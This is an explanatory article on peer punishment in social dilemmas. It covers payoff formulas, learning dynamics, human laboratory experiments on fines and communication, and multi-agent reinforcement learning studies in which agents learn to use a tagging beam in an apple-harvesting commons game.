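# Peer punishment among learning agents

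## What is peer punishment, and how does it change the game that agents learn?

Peer punishment, or sanctioning, is a penalty that one agent imposes on another of equal standing, usually at some loss to itself and without the backing of a central authority. Economists and biologists have long studied it as one explanation of why people cooperate when each would gain by not doing so. More recently, computer scientists have added it to simulated worlds of learning agents, which are programs that start by acting more or less at random and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they collect. An agent that penalises another's defection makes defection less rewarding. Whether agents learn to use punishment to enforce cooperation or to get ahead of their rivals depends a good deal on the game and on the terms of the punishment.

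### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The smallest example is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. A player therefore gets 0.1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets 1 less if both defect than if both cooperate.

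Papers on learning agents often use a looser definition of a social dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires that mutual cooperation be better than mutual defection, and that a player have at least one reason to defect. The reason may be greed (defecting against a cooperator earns a higher reward than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector earns a higher reward than cooperating with it). The prisoner's dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. A player in a Stag Hunt who expects the others to cooperate already wants to cooperate, so a fine is needed less there than in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the others do.

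With more than two players, the standard case is the public goods game. Each player chooses how much to pay into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players. A street lamp funded by subscription is similar, since it also lights the road for residents who gave nothing. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free-riding.

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and each user's harvest leaves less for the others. In a fishery, the usual example, a boat keeps all of its catch, but every boat then has fewer fish left to catch. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that one careful user cannot save the resource alone. That user harvests less but still suffers from the depletion the others cause.

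Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a small video game of each type, for five agents moving on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and the cleaner earns nothing directly for the work. In Harvest, apples regrow by themselves, but only near other apples, so everybody has to hold back to keep a patch growing. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three apples remain close by, 0.5% if one remains, and no chance once the patch is bare.

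Both are Markov games, the general name for games that unfold over many steps. At each step, each agent sees part of the world's state and picks an action. The combined actions move the world to a new state, partly by chance, and give each agent its own reward. In Harvest, the state includes the position of every apple and agent, each agent sees a small window around itself, and an apple gives a reward of 1.

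No action in Harvest is labeled "defect", so *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) defines the dilemma over policies, meaning whole ways of behaving. The game must have one set of policies that count as cooperation and another that count as defection, and their average payoffs must satisfy the same inequalities as in the simple matrix game. Cooperation in such games is a matter of degree, so the researcher has to choose a threshold, for instance on a scale of how aggressive a policy is. An agent deciding whether to punish has a harder version of the same task, because it must tell overharvesting from ordinary harvesting by looking at the screen.

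The agents in most of this work are independent learners. An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment, much as a commuter finds out which road is quicker at eight o'clock without asking why the other drivers are on it. A common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and after each step it shifts the estimate towards what it has just seen:

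Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

In this update, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future reward counts. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. A fine affects such an agent only by lowering r.

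### Fee and fine

Let g be what agent i earns from the game itself, c the fee that a punisher pays, and δ the fine that its target suffers. Agent i's payoff is then

u = g − c × (number of agents that i punishes) − δ × (number of agents that punish i)

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula but adds a weight between 0 and 1 to each act of punishment, so that a punisher can pay part of the fee to inflict part of the fine.

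The formula does not depend on what the target did, so agents can fine cooperators as easily as defectors. Fining cooperators is called antisocial punishment. No one receives the fee or the fine, which is why *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes peer punishment as destroying value twice over. Collective return, the sum of all agents' payoffs over an episode, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes fees and fines.

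The punisher may or may not have a stake in the act it punishes. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, simulate both cases with agents that play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In direct punishment, the two partners each decide whether to punish the other after a round. In third-party punishment, the program picks two outsiders at random, and each decides whether to punish one of the players. A contributor who fines a free-rider in a public goods game is punishing directly, since the free-rider has lowered its payoff. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, instead study bystanders. Their agents forage for plentiful berries and can punish one another for eating a forbidden kind, even though eating it does the neighbours little harm.

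A penalty can either lower the target's score directly or keep the target from playing for a while. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Perolat and colleagues instead gave their agents a time-out beam, which removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps without changing anyone's score. Hitting another agent with a beam that freezes or removes it is called tagging, or zapping. The formula still applies, but c and δ now vary. The fee is the apples that the tagger could have picked while it was chasing and aiming, and the fine is the apples that the target misses, which can range from none in an empty orchard to many in a full one. Unlike a fine deducted from the target's score, a time-out may also leave more apples for the tagger, which can make up for the fee. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that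 acquires social norms from public sanctions*, count indirect harm such as missed apples as sanctioning, provided that all the agents know which events are sanctions.

Peer punishment also differs from enforcement by a police force, a court or software that reduces the offender's payoff. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a comparison of ways to write rules for groups of AI agents, counts a rule as peer punishment only if it tells an agent to voluntarily give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. A penalty that an overseer administers does not count, whatever it is called. Some systems combine central and peer enforcement. Köster and colleagues cite medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and private people enforced it. Similarly, in their own simulation, the program marks an agent that has eaten a forbidden berry, and the other agents decide whether to punish it.

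Where designers set an explicit fee and fine, they have chosen very different ones.

| Work | Fee to the punisher | Fine to the target | Fine per unit of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| *Internal vs. External* | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Köster and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Tang and colleagues, public goods game | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

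Rewards for punishing can offset some or all of the fee, so these figures need care. Köster and colleagues give the punisher 35 points if the target had broken a rule, so a justified punishment earns a net 15. Dasgupta and Musolesi refund 7 or 12 points for punishing a defector, depending on the experiment, which turns the fee of 10 into a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. Without a refund, their ratio would be poor, since *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) observes that punishment is likely to fail when its costs exceed the fines. A result from a setting where the punisher gives up 1 point to take 50 from the target is weak evidence about a setting where it takes only 1.

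### Five players and a pot

Tang and colleagues analyze a public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 each and a multiplier of 3. If all five contribute, the pot of 5 grows to 15 and each player gets back 3, a net gain of 2. If one player keeps its money, the pot of 4 grows to 12 and each player gets 2.4. The free-rider's net gain is the full 2.4, while each contributor's is 1.4.

The temptation is 0.4 however many others contribute, because each unit put into the pot returns only 0.6 to the player who contributed it. All five players face this temptation, and if none of them contributes, they gain nothing.

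Players can now fine one another after seeing who contributed, with c = δ = 0.3. If all four contributors punish the free-rider, it loses 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and ends the round with 1.2. Each contributor gives up 0.3 to punish and ends with 1.1. The group's total drops from 8.0 to 5.6.

| What happens in the round | Free-rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
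| All five contribute | – | – | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| One free-rides, nobody punishes | 2.4 | – | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| One free-rides, one punishes | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| One free-rides, two punish | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| One free-rides, three punish | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| One free-rides, four punish | 1.2 | 1.1 | – | 5.6 |

With four punishers, a free-rider earns 2.4 − 4δ, compared with the 2 it would have earned by contributing, so free-riding is the worse choice when δ > 0.1. Tang and colleagues derive the same threshold from the learning rule. They find that gradient ascent, the hill-climbing method that trains their agents, increases a player's probability of contributing once δ exceeds 0.1.

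The condition assumes that contributors go unpunished. More generally, the number of extra fines a player receives for free-riding rather than contributing, multiplied by δ, must exceed 0.4. If all four agents fine everyone, whether or not they contribute, the group becomes poorer and the incentive to free-ride is unchanged.

In the round when it happens, the punishment destroys 2.4 units and creates none, so it benefits the group only if it changes later rounds. If the free-rider contributes from then on, the group earns 10 units per round instead of 8, and the gain exceeds the loss after two rounds. If the free-rider doesn't change, the group would have been better off not punishing.

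### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose one of the four contributors keeps its 0.3 and leaves the punishing to the other three. It ends the round with 1.4, while they end with 1.1. The free-rider ends with 1.5, well short of the 2 it could have had, so the fines still deter it, and the contributor that didn't punish loses nothing.

Each of the other three can reason in the same way. Once the contributions are in, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.3 and returns nothing in that round, whatever anyone else does. If all four decline to punish, the free-rider's payoff goes back to 2.4. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone gains when defectors are punished, so each agent prefers that others do the punishing. In *The evolution of punishing institutions*, Salahshour (2020) attributes the difficulty to costly punishment being altruistic itself, so an account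 of cooperation that relies on it still has to explain altruism.

The table shows that not everyone in the group has to punish. With δ = 0.3, a free-rider earns less than a contributor if there are two punishers (1.8 against 2), but more if there is only one (2.1 against 2). A third and fourth punisher reduce payoffs without being needed for deterrence, but if exactly two agents punish, deterrence fails when either stops. Many people in laboratory games do pay to punish, and researchers have tried reputations, payments to punishers and fines for those who fail to punish to get artificial agents to do the same.

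### What learning adds

So far, the players have known the rules and could calculate what free-riding would cost them. A credible threat may be enough to deter such players. If everyone expects four fines for free-riding, nobody free-rides, so nobody pays a fee to punish. A threat alone has no effect on an independent learner, which learns that free-riding loses money only by trying it.

A learner stops free-riding sooner when more agents punish it. For example, a Q-learner that counts only the current round's payoff might estimate the payoff from contributing at 2.0 and from free-riding at 2.4, so it free-rides. Suppose four punishers then cut the payoff from free-riding to 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value that Zhao and colleagues use, the learner's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1.2 each round, from 2.4 to 2.28, 2.17, 2.07 and 1.99. After these four rounds, the learner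 switches to contributing. The switch takes six rounds with three punishers and eleven with two. It never happens with one, because free-riding still pays 2.1, which is more than the 2.0 from contributing.

So a contributor who skips punishing does some harm, because the lesson takes six rounds instead of four. On these numbers, though, its own total reward is the same either way. If it skips, it collects 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 over the six rounds. If it punishes, it gets four rounds at 1.1 and two at 2.0, which is also 8.4. A learner will still tend to skip, because the fee lowers its reward at once, while the gain arrives rounds later and seems unrelated to its own action.

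Punishment must also be frequent enough to work. If all four contributors punish, but only in some rounds, the free-rider's average payoff falls below 2 only if they punish in more than a third of rounds. Less frequent punishment lowers everyone's payoff without, on average, teaching the free-rider to contribute. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation of Q-learners on a lattice, cooperators punished neighbouring defectors with a fixed probability, and raising that probability generally raised cooperation.

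The learner can also easily unlearn this. Once its estimate for free-riding has dropped to 1.99, it stops free-riding, and the estimate stays where it is until the learner eventually tries free-riding again at random. If the punishers have stopped punishing by then, it collects 2.4 and the estimate rises to 2.03, which is enough to make it resume free-riding. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a related problem for punishers. Their agents learn to predict which acts the group will punish, but once an act dies out, they get no more examples of it and may forget that the group punished it.

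Agents therefore have to experience punishment before they learn to comply with a rule, so compliance has to wait until other agents can punish effectively. Köster and colleagues' berry-foraging agents learned in this order. Successful punishments of rule-breakers rose early in training, as the agents got better at aiming, and fell only later, as they began to leave the forbidden berries alone.

The same experiment shows why a penalty has to come soon after the act it punishes. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, but the poison took effect 100 steps after the meal, and the agent could have eaten many other berries by then. Populations learned to avoid the poisonous colour only when there was a rule against eating it, because a neighbour's beam could hit the eater much sooner than the poison took effect. Hughes and colleagues found something similar in Harvest. They motivated their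 punishers with a pseudo-reward, a signal the designer adds inside the agent, that made earning less than others unpleasant. When they delayed that signal so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, effective policing did not develop.

Punishing free-riding promptly is not enough if the same penalty also follows good behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues measure how much more likely an agent is to be zapped for free-riding than for doing the work the group favours, and call the difference a teaching signal. For a learning agent, this difference plays the same role as the gap in fines in the five-player game. It should be close to zero early in training, when every agent zaps more or less at random.

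Learning also makes the fee matter, even though the deterrence condition contains δ and no c. Tang and colleagues trained agents across a grid of fees and fines. A fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every fee they tried, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2, twice the theoretical minimum, did so only when the fee was 0.4 or less. They attribute this to high fees making it harder for agents to learn to cooperate when the fine is small.

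Punishment can reduce cooperation, as a model by Zhao and colleagues shows. Only cooperators punish in this model, and they do not choose when, so a learner in effect treats the fee for punishing as a loss from cooperating. That loss is largest for a cooperator surrounded by defectors. Without punishment, about 47% of the players cooperated. With a fee of 0.4 and a fine of 0.62, cooperation died out, while raising the fine to 0.63 brought cooperation to a high level.

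When punishment isn't built in, agents that try it lose reward or time before they see any benefit, and they may stop before others have been punished often enough to learn from it. Perolat and colleagues saw this at the start of training, when apples were still plentiful. Their agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it. Tang and colleagues report that giving standard independent learners a punishment action often fails to produce cooperation.

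## What have experiments with people shown about punishment?

Independent learners tend to stop punishing before it has changed anyone's behaviour, but people in laboratory experiments keep punishing. Since the early 1990s, economists have put volunteers into social dilemmas with real money at stake and let them pay to fine one another. Many do so, even when they cannot gain from it. Researchers measure cooperation by how much people contribute to a pot or limit their use of a resource, and earnings by payoffs after fees and fines. Punishment often raises contributions and lowers payoffs in the same experiment.

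### Fines and talk in a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested three ways for people to manage a common-pool resource: only talking, only fining, and a single conversation followed by repeated chances to fine. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarised the findings of these and later experiments.

Eight people each received tokens in every round and split them between a safe investment and the shared resource. A player with e tokens who put x of them into the resource earned

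u = w(e − x) + (x / X) F(X)

w is the fixed return on a token in the safe investment, X is the number of tokens that all eight players put into the resource, and F(X) is the resource's total yield. Each player gets a share of the yield in proportion to the tokens they put in. Beyond a certain point, each added token lowers the return on everyone's tokens, but the player who adds it bears only part of that loss. The group earned most when the players put in a total of 36 tokens. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 8 each, or 64 in total.

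Players with 25 tokens each overused the resource even more than that. Their return from it averaged −3% of the maximum, so the safe investment would have paid slightly better. Groups with only 10 tokens per player could do less damage and reached 37%, close to the prediction for self-interested players.

After ten rounds, players in some of the 25-token groups learned that they could now pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Players fined one another often, although the same theory predicts that nobody will pay to do so. They did it more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined the heaviest users, although a few fines looked like revenge by people who had been fined.

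| Arrangement, with 25 tokens per player | Return before fees and fines (% of maximum) | Return after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3 | −3 |
| Fines only | 39 | gain wiped out |
| Talking before every round, no fines | 62 | 62 |
| One conversation, then fines | 85 | 69 |
| Agreement and fines chosen by the group | 93 | about 90 |

Fines alone stopped the worst of the overuse, but only brought groups to roughly the level that theory predicts for selfish players, and the fees and fines cost as much as the groups had gained. When players could talk, nothing bound them to their promises, yet those with 25 tokens broke them only 13% of the time. Players could see the group's total but not who had exceeded the agreed amount, so they punished the unknown culprit by scolding. This cost no money, and Ostrom reports that it often worked.

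The groups in the last row had already played the earlier versions. Six of these groups met to decide how many tokens to invest, whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four reached an agreement, and their members broke it 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree averaged 56% of the maximum, with a defection rate of 42%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the groups were not assigned to agree or disagree, and people who can settle on a rule may be the ones who would have cooperated anyway.

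### Partners and strangers

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied groups of four playing a public goods game. Some groups stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every round. A player with fixed partners may pay a fee to punish a group member in order to benefit from that member's higher contributions in later rounds. A player who is about to change groups has much less to gain from punishing.

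In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the same two economists removed this motive by ensuring that no two people met more than once. If a fined free-rider contributed more afterwards, the benefit went to strangers. People still punished free-riders, and contributions rose. In the earlier experiment, contributions rose almost to the maximum when partners stayed the same.

A learner that cares only about its own payoff would have no reason to punish under the 2002 rules, no matter how long it trained or how far ahead it looked. The people who paid to punish must have wanted something besides money. The usual explanation is that they were angry at free-riders. This matters for the design of artificial agents because a program has no such motive unless its designer adds one.

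Engelmann and Nikiforakis list both of Fehr and Gächter's papers and the 1992 common-pool experiments among studies in which groups often earned less when they could punish. They add that earnings tended to improve as the sessions went on, because cooperation rose and there was less to punish. If so, the experiments may have ended too soon to show punishment raising earnings overall.

### Ten rounds or fifty

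Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested that possibility in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, which the University of Nottingham summarised in *The benefits of punishment* (2008). Groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could keep or contribute each one. A kept token was worth 1 to the player, and a contributed token was worth 0.5 to each of the three members. With punishment, a player could give up 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

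A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 10, and the group loses 10 overall. The other two players can cancel that gain by spending 2 tokens each, which costs the free-rider 12. The fees and fines total 16 tokens. If the free-rider then contributes everything, the group recovers that amount within two rounds and profits from every round after that. If the game is about to end, or the free-rider has to be punished several times, the group may never recover the loss.

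People who could punish contributed more in both the 10-round and 50-round games, but punishment moderately reduced earnings in the 10-round games and greatly increased them in the 50-round games. Gächter told Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that free-riders learn there are punishers in the group, so "punishment just works as a threat".

Average earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth and final round, according to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Some players tried free-riding, and others punished even though no one would have a later round in which to reform. Sefton took this late punishment as a sign that people punished partly out of emotion. Engelmann and Nikiforakis caution that the long-run result comes from an experiment with a particular set of punishment strategies. Players with other options, such as retaliation, might not settle down so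 peacefully.

### Harvesting in real time

In all of these games, players decide once per round and then see the results. The experiment in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) was more like a fishery. Each participant steered an avatar around a shared screen, competing with the others to collect star-shaped tokens, as a screenshot in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) shows. The resource varied over space and time, so where and when people harvested mattered as well as how much they took. Of the experiments with people described here, this one is the most similar to Harvest, the apple-picking game for learning agents.

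People again paid to fine one another, but fines alone did not increase the total harvest, even before subtracting what they cost. Communication did increase it, and fines helped only when combined with communication. This is a worse result for punishment than in the 1992 game, where fines raised returns before subtracting fees and fines.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later common-pool experiment with a similar outcome. Punishment had raised cooperation in games with linear returns, where each extra unit contributed is worth the same as the last. This experiment used nonlinear returns, and punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not people could talk to each other. Talking was significantly more effective than punishment.

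One plausible explanation is that people find it harder to see who deserves a fine. In a standard public goods game, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, so anyone who gives less stands out. In a harvesting game, the best amount to take is somewhere between nothing and everything, and when the game is live, it depends on how many tokens are left and where they are. Players who have talked to each other at least share an idea of how much is too much.

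### One game in 360 versions

The experiments differ in length, group size, fees, fines, opportunities to talk and the resource, so when their results conflict, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (MIT Sloan, 2026) counts more than 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games, most of which test one or a few factors while holding the rest fixed.

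Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026). Their 2025 preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, gives the ranges.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2–20 players |
| Game length | 1–30 rounds |
| Contribution type | any amount, or all or nothing |
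| Contribution framing | money starts with the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out) |
| Return to each player per coin contributed | 0.06–0.7 coins |
| Chat | on or off |
| Others' earnings, fines and rewards | visible or hidden |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders | revealed or hidden |
| Number of rounds | known or unknown |
| Punishment | on or off |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1–4 coins |
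| Fine per coin spent | 1–4 coins |
| Reward-giving | on or off |
| Reward per coin spent | 0.5–1.5 coins |

Each experiment consisted of a pair of conditions that were identical except that one allowed punishment. In the first wave, the researchers chose 320 conditions with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly through a space with many dimensions, and generally ran each condition with a single group. This tested many settings but measured each one noisily. In the second wave, they drew 40 new conditions (20 pairs) at random, announced them in advance and ran each with 8 to 12 groups.

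7,100 people recruited online made 147,618 decisions, of which 102,343 were contributions, 29,804 were rewards and 15,471 were punishments. Nobody took part twice. In every round, each player received 20 coins and decided how many to contribute, then saw what the others had contributed and could punish or reward them if their version of the game allowed it.

To compare payoffs across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues put each group on a common scale:

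normalized efficiency = (E − D) / (C − D)

E is what the group earned after all fees, fines and rewards. Without any punishment or reward, the group would have earned D if nobody had ever contributed and C if everybody had always contributed everything. In the five-player example with one free-rider, the group earns 8 of a possible 10 without punishment and scores 0.80. When all four contributors fine the free-rider, the score for the round drops to 0.56, although contributions are the same.

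Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. But average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The second drop is less certain because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. In a public goods game without fines or rewards, efficiency is the share of the endowment that the group contributes, so the gap between 80% contributed and an efficiency of 0.63 shows roughly how much the fees and fines destroyed in the first wave.

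The effects varied widely around these averages, depending on the setting. Alsobay and colleagues report a range from a 43% improvement in welfare to a 44% reduction. The 43% comes from the first wave, where they had to pool similar settings into 20 clusters to get usable estimates. Efficiency rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best cluster and fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst. In the more precise second wave, the largest loss was again 44%, but the largest gain was 29%, from 0.63 to 0.81.

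The extremes probably overstate the real spread, since the best and worst of 20 noisy estimates are usually partly due to luck. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for 34% to 37% of the variation in measured effects, and sampling error for the rest. Still, their tests mostly rule out chance as the whole explanation, and the second wave again showed large gains in some settings and large losses in others.

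### Predicting when punishment pays

If the differences are real, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the 20 new pairs. Each model predicted a game's efficiency with punishment from the game's features and the efficiency that groups had reached without punishment. Someone who runs a group and is deciding whether to let its members fine one another would have roughly the same information.

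The best model was an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks the coefficients of features that add little. Here it also included the product of every pair of features, so the effect of one feature, such as game length, could depend on another, such as chat. It explained 53% of the variation in the new settings, compared with always guessing the average from the first wave. Ordinary regression explained 38%.

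The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public. The academics' average forecast explained 2% of the variation and the public's explained 5%, so neither was much better than guessing the average. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. With only 20 new settings, the size of the model's lead is uncertain, and the confidence interval for its advantage over the academics just includes zero. Even so, decades of literature on which factors matter did not help the academics work out what those factors would do in combination.

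To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the new settings and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling chat raised the prediction error by 60%. Contribution framing had the next largest effect, at 18%, and shuffling game length raised the error by 11.5%. The model consistently predicted better results from punishment when players could chat.

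This estimate may still include some of the general benefit of talking, which Ostrom had already found without fines. The model reduces this problem by accounting for how groups did without punishment, but only imperfectly, because in the first wave that figure usually came from a single group.

Talk is also likely to improve punishment itself. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can chat can tell each other what they expect and what they will punish, which may reduce arbitrary fines and retaliation. Players can also agree on who will punish, so that no more of them pay the fee than deterrence requires. Without chat, all of them may fine the same person, or each may leave it to the others. The experiment only switched chat on or off, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right or what people need to say.

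### Longer games help groups that can talk

Playing more rounds made punishment more beneficial only when the players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suppose that groups that talk agree on a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it, so they gain from cooperation for many rounds while paying few fees. In groups that never agree on a norm, extra rounds may just lead to more fines.

This seems at odds with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's finding, since their players could not talk and still did better with punishment over 50 rounds. The two results could both be right. The longest games in the 2026 experiment had 30 rounds, and the groups were often much larger than three, which makes it harder for players to work out what the others expect without talking. A pattern across hundreds of settings can also fail in a particular one. But the claim that punishment benefits groups in the long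 run is too general, and a small group with fixed membership may be a favourable case.

Long games with chat brought less benefit when players could see what the others earned. The experiment cannot show why. Players who see that non-punishers earn more may become less willing to pay to punish, which would be an example of the second-order free-rider problem. They may also find it easier to identify whoever fined them and retaliate.

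Contribution framing also interacted with how much players could contribute. When they could contribute any amount, punishment worked better if the money started in the pot and they had to withdraw it. But when they had to contribute all or nothing, the same default made punishment work worse. The researchers had no ready explanation for this reversal, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it until someone replicates it.

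The fine per unit of fee was the least useful feature for prediction. This is surprising because it is the quantity theorists would look at first, and because Ostrom found that people fine more when each fine takes more from the target. The two findings can both be true, since cheaper or stronger fines may deter more free-riding but also destroy more money. Alsobay and colleagues think that context may matter more than the mechanics of the fine, but they acknowledge that the model may have picked up quirks of the first wave.

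Fines in this experiment took between 1 and 4 coins for each coin the punisher spent, whereas designers of learning agents have chosen ratios from 0.3 to 50, so the finding has little bearing on games at either extreme. It also concerns people, who already have ideas about fairness and can take a small fine as a sign of disapproval. An independent learner receives only a lower reward, so the size of the fine may matter more for it.

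### From the laboratory to policy

The researchers warn against turning these results into rules for real institutions. "There is a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings", Almaatouq told MIT Sloan, giving vaccination and recycling as examples. He advises policymakers who want to know how an intervention will work to run this kind of experiment in the setting where they would use it. He and his colleagues claim to have shown that researchers can use the method to find out when an effect appears and when it doesn't.

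Alsobay and colleagues recruited all their participants from two online platforms and did not vary the population they studied. Earlier research found that the effect of punishment differs considerably between societies. They therefore regard their estimate of the model's predictive accuracy as optimistic, because the model has not been tested on a different population.

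## What do learning agents do with a tagging action?

Independent learners begin without people's ideas about fairness, so they learn to use a punishing action only if it earns them reward. In a 2017 commons game, Perolat and colleagues gave twelve such learners a beam that removes a rival from play and let them learn how to use it. The agents first stopped using the beam, then ruined the resource, and finally fired at one another so much that the resource recovered. Most of the evidence suggests that they were fighting over food rather than punishing one another.

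### The commons game

Twelve agents walk around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. The chance that an empty spot grows a new apple at any step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10% with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 10 steps to regrow in a full patch and about 100 in a thin one. A bare patch stays bare until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. The Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues has the same design but different regrowth rates.

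Agents can move, turn, stand still or fire the time-out beam, which removes its target from the game for 25 steps. In a similar laboratory game, people paid a fee to impose a fine. Perolat and colleagues preferred the beam to fines because it affects what happens in the game, not just the scores.

Each agent trains its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values of the possible actions from the picture on the agent's screen. An agent sees itself in blue and everyone else in red, so it cannot tell the others apart. The network receives only the current picture, so the agent has no memory of who stripped a patch ten steps ago. With these limits, an agent could at most learn to fire at whoever is currently standing in a thin patch.

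### Four measures

One agent's score is a poor indicator of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues track four group-level measures. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the number of apples agent i collects.

Efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability: S = the average over agents of tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects its apples

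Peace: P = N − (total steps that agents spend timed out) / T

Efficiency is the collective return per step. It counts only apples, because firing the beam or being hit by it doesn't change an agent's reward. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount. With twelve agents, it falls to about 0.08 if one agent takes everything. Sustainability is around 500 when agents collect apples steadily throughout an episode, and lower when the group depletes them early.

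Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it is 12 if nobody fires. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so 40 hits in an episode lower peace by 1. The measure does not distinguish between hits on agents that were ruining a patch and hits on agents that were leaving apples to regrow.

### From plenty to ruin and back

In the first phase of training, until about episode 900, the agents start out moving at random and eat whatever apples they bump into. They harvest so poorly that the stock stays healthy, and efficiency is close to its peak. Peace rises as they learn not to use the beam.

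By about episode 900, the agents have become good at finding apples. From then until about episode 1,500, they harvest so fast that the stock cannot recover. At the worst point, the map is bare halfway through the episode. The group collects less than half as many apples as it did when the agents acted at random, and every agent gets fewer.

Recovery begins after about episode 1,500. Agents discover that when apples are very scarce, tagging a neighbour leaves them an apple that the neighbour would otherwise have eaten. They then learn to tag when apples are less scarce, and later when apples are fairly abundant. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb back and end slightly above where they started.

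### Why fighting helped the apples

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active harvesters. If the agents land, say, 120 hits in an episode, three of the twelve are out of play at any given moment. The other nine put less pressure on the patches, so they can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the stock.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) independently supports the idea that the number of players matters. In a related apple-harvesting game, groups of two to four learners maintained good results in all five training runs, but over-harvesting set in as the researchers added players. With more players, an agent that eats an apple bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth.

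When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended considerably lower than in the run with the beam. The beam may have helped by keeping agents out of play or by teaching them to stay away from thin patches, but this comparison cannot show which, because disabling the beam removes both effects. A useful control would be a run in which the program removes agents at random, as often as the beam did. If the apples lasted as well in that run, it would not matter whom the agents aimed at.

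### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to hold a territory, roaming over a smaller part of the map than the others and driving them out with the beam. It harvested sustainably there and collected more apples than the others did.

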